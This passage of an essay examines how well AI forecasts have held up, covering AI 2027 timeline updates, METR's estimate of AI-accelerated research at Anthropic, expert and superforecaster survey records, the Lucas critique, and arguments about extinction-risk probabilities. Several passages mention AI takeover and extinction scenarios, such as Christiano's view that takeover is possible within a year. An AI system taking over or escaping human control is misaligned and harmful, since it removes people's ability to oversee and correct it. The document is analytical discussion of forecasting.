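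As more results came in, the score rose. A note from July 2026 put it at about 75 percent, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90 percent. These are averages since April 2025, so recent progress must have been faster. If reality covered 65 percent of the story's first 9 months and 80 percent of its first 16, then in the last 7 months it covered

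(16 × 0.80 − 9 × 0.65) / 7 ≈ 0.99

of the predicted distance, almost exactly the story's own pace. Using 70 or 90 percent instead of 80 gives anything from 0.76 to 1.22, and the authors may have weighted the predictions differently each time. Still, somebody who quoted "65 percent" in the summer of 2026 was relying on an old score.

### How the press read the new dates

Around the turn of the year the AI Futures Project released a new model, and several newspapers reported that its forecasters were backing down. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* all compared the old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new figure of a different kind.

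All four used the date the model gave with every parameter set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of many simulations. By default, the website showed that date using Lifland's settings, but the newspapers attributed it to Kokotajlo. The *Washington Post* also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did push back their forecasts, though. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers had the direction right but exaggerated the size of the change. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median overstates his change by a year, because his earlier median was 2028.

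Over a longer period, the forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both men pushed their dates later in 2025, then moved them earlier again. The table gives their medians for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

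| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The faster growth came from measurements, but his cut was the sort of intuitive adjustment that had bothered titotal.

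By August they were looking for alternatives to time horizons, which they now thought had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, and, as titotal had argued a year earlier, disagreements about the superexponential curve could produce vastly different dates.

Their favourite replacement was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. This model is much easier to check than the old one, and its date doesn't depend on a curve that becomes infinite. But the estimate of current uplift was still a judgment. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because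 keen users of AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4.

### Ahead of the scenario

In November 2026, the prediction that had been furthest behind schedule moved ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the AI 2027 scenario reaches about five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by November.

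The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

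The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate from these scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

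A simple way to separate AI's contribution is

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + share due to AI × (total speed-up − 1)

With METR's 1.9 and 80 percent, this gives 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. Other values give quite different answers:

| Total speed-up | AI responsible for 50% | AI responsible for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
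| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

The "five months ahead" figure therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, and the second is a guess that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered but not what it had seen, so readers of the report have to trust its judgment.

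In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full report. She took its conclusion as given and asked how much faster researchers must be working. Computing power also drives progress, and AI's help with research does not directly increase it, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of that figure. Improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, so she settled on about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

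Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They reached these figures in several ways. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only those runs of their August model that matched METR's estimate. This method is questionable because the model gave that estimate less than a 4 percent chance, so the matching runs are unusual. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure was wrong, those runs may be no better a guide than the discarded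 ones. They were unsure why the model had been wrong. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and most of them also give dates in 2027.

The replies to METR's report mostly accepted that progress had sped up but disagreed about the cause or what would follow. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The acceleration would then still be real, but smaller. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which do more computation before answering. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

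Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors included AI speeding up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up, but a shortage could still occur later. Paul Christiano was more alarmed. He now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

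### Which faults each method could find

If titotal had waited, as he originally planned, he would have seen progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace in February and a key measure five months ahead in November. He would not have learned from either result that the curve became infinite whatever its starting point, or that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench calculation. A forecaster can get the early predictions right with a curve that makes no sense later on. Even the grade of 1.04 for time horizons was possible only because somebody discovered that the public graph didn't come from the model.

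Reading the code was a poor way to tell whether the date was too early or too late. Corrections helped move Lifland's median from 2031 to 2033, and he later moved it to 2035. By November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right this time, correcting real mistakes made his forecast less accurate, much as deferring to superforecasters would have made Cotra's less accurate. The original model's errors may have partly offset something it left out, as Mitchell's did in his 1970 climate projection.

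The scorecard did show that events were catching up with the scenario. It also provided the best evidence against the authors' August 2026 model, which was too slow on the one quantity that the rest of the scenario depends on. Since the 2025 predictions were mostly too fast and the August model was too slow, someone who knows only this record should put a wider range around the authors' dates, but has little reason to move them all later.

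As of December 2026, nobody can grade the claims that made the scenario famous. Revenue, chips and benchmark scores could all stay on schedule without AI taking over AI research. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If none appears by then, that will count against the scenario but hardly against Lifland, who in August gave even an automated coder only a 10 percent chance of arriving by June.

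## When a record does not carry over to new conditions

A builder who finished eight kitchens late will probably finish the ninth late too. That record is less useful to someone hiring him to mend a roof, and almost useless to someone asking him what the house will be worth in twenty years. It can also become a poor guide to his kitchens. If he hires two more carpenters and starts keeping cupboards in stock, a customer who still adds four weeks to his promised finish date is allowing for delays that have mostly gone away.

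The same problems can arise when critics judge AI forecasts. Most graded predictions concern benchmark scores and revenue a year or two ahead, while the disputed ones concern jobs, scientific research and human survival over decades. AI has also improved faster since about 2024, so habits that once gave a forecaster accurate dates may no longer work.

### Lucas on economic models

Economists in the 1970s used large statistical models to forecast the next few quarters and to advise governments on what a new policy would do. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, acknowledged the forecasters' "unquestioned success" in the short term, but argued that it was no reason to trust the policy advice.

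He described the models with one general equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for government policy and other outside influences, and e is a random shock. θ is a set of numbers, such as the share of extra income that people spend, that economists estimate from past data. To test a policy, an economist enters new values of x and keeps θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore θ.

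His best-known example is the tendency of output to rise when inflation does. Suppose a seller notices that the price of her goods has gone up. She can't tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising, so she guesses that it is a bit of both and produces more. Across the whole economy, this gives

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent, sellers expect 2 percent, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5 percent (k = 0.5). In years when inflation reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. An economist could observe this pattern for decades and forecast well with it. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent to get the extra output, sellers come to expect 4 percent, and output returns to normal because the inflation is no longer a surprise.

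Lucas also explained why a good record could hide this. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, corrected for their latest errors and mostly ignored data from before 1947. Those habits were sensible, but they let a model forecast well in the short run even if it described the economy wrongly. If θ drifts a little each year, next quarter's forecast can be accurate even if the model's long-run predictions are worthless.

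The resulting errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would increase investment, assuming that firms expected the credit to last. But a firm that expects the credit to end has a strong reason to buy its machines now. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. By his calculation, switching it on would increase the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the older method implied, though he expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller ratio. Here the policy has a larger effect than the model predicts, whereas the inflation policy has a smaller one. So we can't work out which way to correct a forecast just from knowing that its record doesn't carry over.

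Lucas thought his argument only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. He also thought economists could predict the effects of a stable, well-understood policy rule if they modelled how people would respond to it. A critic therefore has to examine the model to find out why the forecasts worked before deciding whether a good record still counts.

### The same survey, six years apart

AI researchers once had an excellent record too. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded their median dates about six years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come late or were overdue, and six had come early. Only one miss, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90 percent range. They had expected AI to manage the history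 essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

In summer 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same questions. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median prediction and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90 percent range. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

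Alexander suspects that the researchers were mostly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks a few years away, harder ones five to ten years away and very hard ones about fifty. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical date moved back three years. That habit gives good dates if progress happens to match the assumed pace, and bad ones when it speeds up. Only about 6 percent of the second group had answered the first survey, so the record reflects the profession more than particular researchers.

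A careful reader could have been suspicious of the forecasts in Grace's survey in 2016. The median date for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. The wording would not have moved the median by 77 years if respondents had a worked-out view of human-level AI.

### Superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters are a harder test because they earned the title by being repeatedly accurate. But their record is mainly on geopolitical questions and, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), over short time horizons. FRI, which studies forecasting methods, compared them with specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They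 went through several stages of discussion and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
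| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better every time, though they too thought each result less likely than not. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so multiplying the ratios between the columns, which favours the experts by about 65 to one, overstates the evidence. A fairer figure is closer to three to one, the ratio from a single typical question.

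The experts' lead may also have little to do with knowledge. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect more from technology in their own field than outsiders do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI since 2022 but less accurate for hydrogen.

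Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, so some of the superforecasters' skill carried over. But neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend. FRI partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

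FRI also wanted to know whether the most accurate short-run forecasters shared a particular view of long-run dangers, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that lets FRI repeat questions to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale from one to ten, where electricity counts as an eight. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

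By the spring, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Anyone who still adjusts superforecasters' forecasts because they expected slower progress than the experts in 2022 is therefore correcting for a belief that many of them have given up.

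They hadn't adjusted their forecasts enough, though. The median superforecaster predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.5 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The AGI dates need careful interpretation because panellists were predicting both what AI would do and what the panel would one day agree on. titotal, who had found the faults in AI 2027's code, showed that FRI had misreported another question of this kind in its first results, and FRI corrected the error.

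### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had done better but had still expected it to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. A forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

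Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, also graded his own forecasts. He had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. By his account, it was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, gives 40.7 percent for the earlier date. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year earlier.

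Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027, which has overall predicted faster progress than occurred, projected that its largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

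Todd had a stake in the answer because in March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Finding that nearly everyone predicted too little progress makes that article look better. But he reports his own misses plainly, and his explanation of them is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that when scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Either mistake would make forecasts too low on many benchmarks, so his misses are not independent evidence.

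### The problem that was thirty years away

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions for which an American institute offers $1 million each.

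The previous survey, in 2023, had given a similar distance, with a median of 27 years according to VentureBeat, which points to 2050. So after a year of progress in AI, the expected date had moved about four years later. The two samples were different and a gap of a few years may mean nothing, but it looks like the habit Alexander described. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys of this kind may also attract researchers who are hopeful about their field, in which case the typical researcher expected an even later date.

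AI solved a Millennium problem for the first time 21 months after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes “blow up”, as Quanta Magazine put it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

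In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in July Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

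Hardly anyone did well on this question. In FRI's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

His explanation is again about the model. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Many people reasonably assumed this in 2025, but it turned out to be wrong in mathematics.

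### Forecasts that were right or too high

Not everybody underestimated AI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
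| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, while Todd, forecasting more than six months later, gave a lower figure for a date a year after theirs. The respondents had some luck with timing, since OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. Even so, the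 claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is less true of the people who expected the fastest progress.

The survey's respondents made their largest errors on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

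Like most forecasters, Todd correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on employment or GDP by now. His graded successes on AI's economic effects therefore consist mainly of expecting little to happen, though this doesn't count against him. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch thinks the survey largely supports Patel, except on revenue.

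### Do the optimists now deserve trust about 2030?

Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that AI will be able to do almost any office job by 2030. Ten forecasts of benchmarks and revenue then turn out too low, and each of these results is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the ten results are independent, they raise the probability to 99.6 percent. If they all have the same cause, they count as one result and raise it to only 33 percent. Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the right figure is much closer to 33 percent.

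A record of short-term forecasts may also not carry over to longer-term ones. Todd's rule for company leaders, that six months means six to 18, could mean that they are up to a year late, or that things take up to three times as long as they say. No number of six-month promises can show which reading is right, because both allow up to 18 months. But for something a leader promises in three years, the first reading allows up to four years and the second up to nine.

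There is also direct evidence that people with different long-term views do about equally well on short-term questions. In FRI's tournament, accuracy was unrelated to estimates of risk by 2100, although most of those questions weren't about AI. In the AI Digest survey, most questions were about AI, and people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than people who expected them later, and if anything slightly worse. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still doubt that high scores will soon change how offices work.

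Lucas's argument applies here. A trend in AI progress depends on what researchers, investors and governments do, and they respond to the trend. If AI takes over more of its own research, even the optimists' dates may turn out too late. If investors lose patience or governments restrict training, dates based on the same trend will be too early. Eighteen months of good forecasts can't show which of these will happen, just as the old inflation data couldn't show what sellers would do under a new policy.

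The optimists can reasonably claim one success beyond benchmarks. Good scores on set problems did lead to original mathematics, although sceptics had said they would not. But a computer can check a proof, and few offices have a comparable way to check a sales plan or a legal strategy. The economist who expects AI to do most office work by 2032 now has better support for her estimates of what AI can do, but little more for her estimates of how quickly firms will hand over the work.

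The same results undermine the long forecasts on the other side even more. Researchers who thought a famous proof was thirty years away were too late by nearly thirty years. The 2047 date that researchers gave for human-level machines in the 2023 survey seems to rest on the same kind of intuition. Since their recent errors have mostly been dates that were too late, a reader has good grounds to expect such machines before 2047, but the record doesn't show how much sooner.

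FRI's next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

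## What to believe after a forecast has been debunked

Consultants tell a city that there is an 8 percent chance of AI taking over most of its office work within ten years. The city's treasurer checks their spreadsheet, finds that the 8 percent comes from a typing error, and throws the report away. Before she read it, she would have put the chance at about 2 percent a year. Over ten years that comes to

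1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. Discrediting the report has more than doubled the probability she should give to the event. An 8 percent chance over ten years is only about 0.8 percent a year, so the report had been reassuring her.

Once an objection has undercut a forecast, readers go back to what they would have believed without the forecast. Somebody who had expected nothing to happen can expect that again, but the treasurer would return to her 2 percent unless she had a reason to give that up too. She might have one if she took the figure from the consultants' previous report, since the same error could lie behind both. She would then need other evidence, such as how quickly offices took up earlier machines. If the error only made the report less reliable, so that she gave it and her own figure equal weight, she would settle on about 13 percent.

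### When a bad forecast is evidence for its opposite

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" is about people who believe the opposite of whatever a fool believes. As *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* summarizes it, the sun doesn't stop shining because the biggest fool alive has said that it is. Refuting an idea's weakest supporters doesn't disprove the idea, because even the best ideas have weak supporters. LessWrong's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* points out that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random will get half of them right. To be wrong nearly every time, a person would need to know a good deal about the answers.

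A prediction counts against itself only if the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is false:

P(prediction | false) > P(prediction | true)

If a pundit predicts a recession before 30 percent of the years that have one and 60 percent of the years that don't, his prediction should halve the odds of a recession. Hardly any pundits have such a record. More often, a pundit predicts a recession every year. His prediction is then equally likely whether or not a recession is coming, so it is no evidence either way. A listener who always bets against him will usually win, but only because recessions are uncommon, and she would win just as often without hearing him.

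Yudkowsky applied the same test to flying saucers, in an article that Alexander (2011) quotes in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*. Embarrassing saucer cults are evidence against aliens only if aliens would make such cults rarer, for instance by suppressing them. Alexander thought the general rule had exceptions. One possible exception is a reader who believed in saucers *because* many other people did, and who should believe less after learning that they all relied on the same faked photograph.

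Dates are easier to get wrong in the same direction every time, because that takes no knowledge of the right answer. A builder who promises kitchens in six weeks and always takes at least ten may simply never think about deliveries. His record is good evidence that the next kitchen will also take more than six weeks, but not that it will never be finished. People make a similar mistake about AI when they go from "the early dates were wrong" to "it won't happen this century".

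### Doubt as a reason to relax

Alexander named a related mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) describes it as arguing that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction caused by AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that people should "take the plunge".

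If astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, Alexander argued, people would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that they were safe. He then tried to find a stronger version of Cowen's argument. One version estimates a low risk of extinction from the hundred or so major inventions since farming began, none of which killed everybody. That estimate depends on which cases are counted, because the dozen or so times that, in Alexander's rough telling, a more intelligent human species appeared and wiped out its predecessor give a rate near 100 percent. If extinction were instead unlikely because it is only one of a hundred things that could happen, anybody could make the starship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit, such as wanting to buy uranium. The last version treats a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander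 recalls doctors doing this early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet done the study.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance isn't much better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. But someone who knows nothing about the starship could then give 50 percent each to the aliens killing everyone, trading with us and flying past. Those add up to 150 percent, so ignorance alone isn't enough to set the probabilities. Alexander didn't use the rule for his own 33 percent estimate of the risk from AI, which he says came from thinking about the question a lot.

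Cowen also had a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. He observed that it is easier to describe how a complicated society could be destroyed than how it will hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, a convincing story about doom is weaker evidence than it feels. But we would still need to know how likely doom was before we heard the story. Cowen judged that by earlier inventions, and he gave no reason to prefer them to Alexander's extinct species as a comparison.

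Being less certain of a date can mean giving an early arrival a higher probability. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to overtake human experts in about 2050, and her forecast is a bell curve around that year with a standard deviation of ten years. She gives it a 2 percent chance of happening before 2030. A critic then convinces her that her inputs are much shakier than she thought, and she doubles the standard deviation to 20 years. The chance before 2030 is now 16 percent. The chance after 2070 has risen by the same amount, and a critic who mentions only that increase commits Alexander's fallacy. Astral Codex Ten accuses many critics of Bio Anchors of doing this. They saw that the model was imperfect and kept assuming that AI was far away, even though the model's largest error had made its dates too late.

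### The case against extinction forecasts

The most serious argument for setting such numbers aside is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that nobody has justified any particular probability of AI killing everyone, though they don't claim that AI is safe. They say a government needs a justification it can explain to the public before it restricts what people may do. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence, and they want readers to ask the same of AI forecasts.

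Past cases could provide a new estimate. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anybody can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems, not the ones people worry about.

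A tested theory could also support a forecast. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Estimates based on the brain's computation rest on assumptions with much less support, and they don't address loss of control.

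That leaves forecasters' judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

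### Can anyone have a record on extinction?

A good enough record could make up for thin reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have one for predicting extinction by AI. Someone who has called many elections correctly has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and they think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have been graded on. They also argue that scores can't be used to identify forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. In their example, forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F would get the better Brier score.

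The trillion depends on an odd detail of their example, which is that F and G forecast *different* events, so that each has separate luck. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores except where the true probability is below G's floor, ε. The average gap in their Brier scores is ε³/3 per question, with a standard deviation of about ε²/√3, so the number of questions needed is about

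n = 3 × 1.645² / ε²

A tournament would need about 81,000 questions to detect a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent, but only about 800 if every question were about an event less likely than that. Detecting one who never goes below one in 10,000 would take about 81,000 questions even if every question were about an event rarer than that. So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, but for the smallest risks it would take far more questions than any realistic tournament could include. This doesn't answer the objection about elections and aliens. A forecaster who proved her skill on thousands of rare floods and bankruptcies would still have to show that it carried over to AI.

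Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical and say they have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability. Part of it is a model-based critique, since they examined the forecasters' reasons and found them thin. But their argument about records differs from the usual record-based critique, because forecasters of extinction have no record, whereas the builder had a bad one. A bad record can support a rival forecast if its errors run mostly in one direction, but a missing record only gives us reason to doubt a forecast, and it counts equally against someone who says 10 percent and someone who says one in a million.

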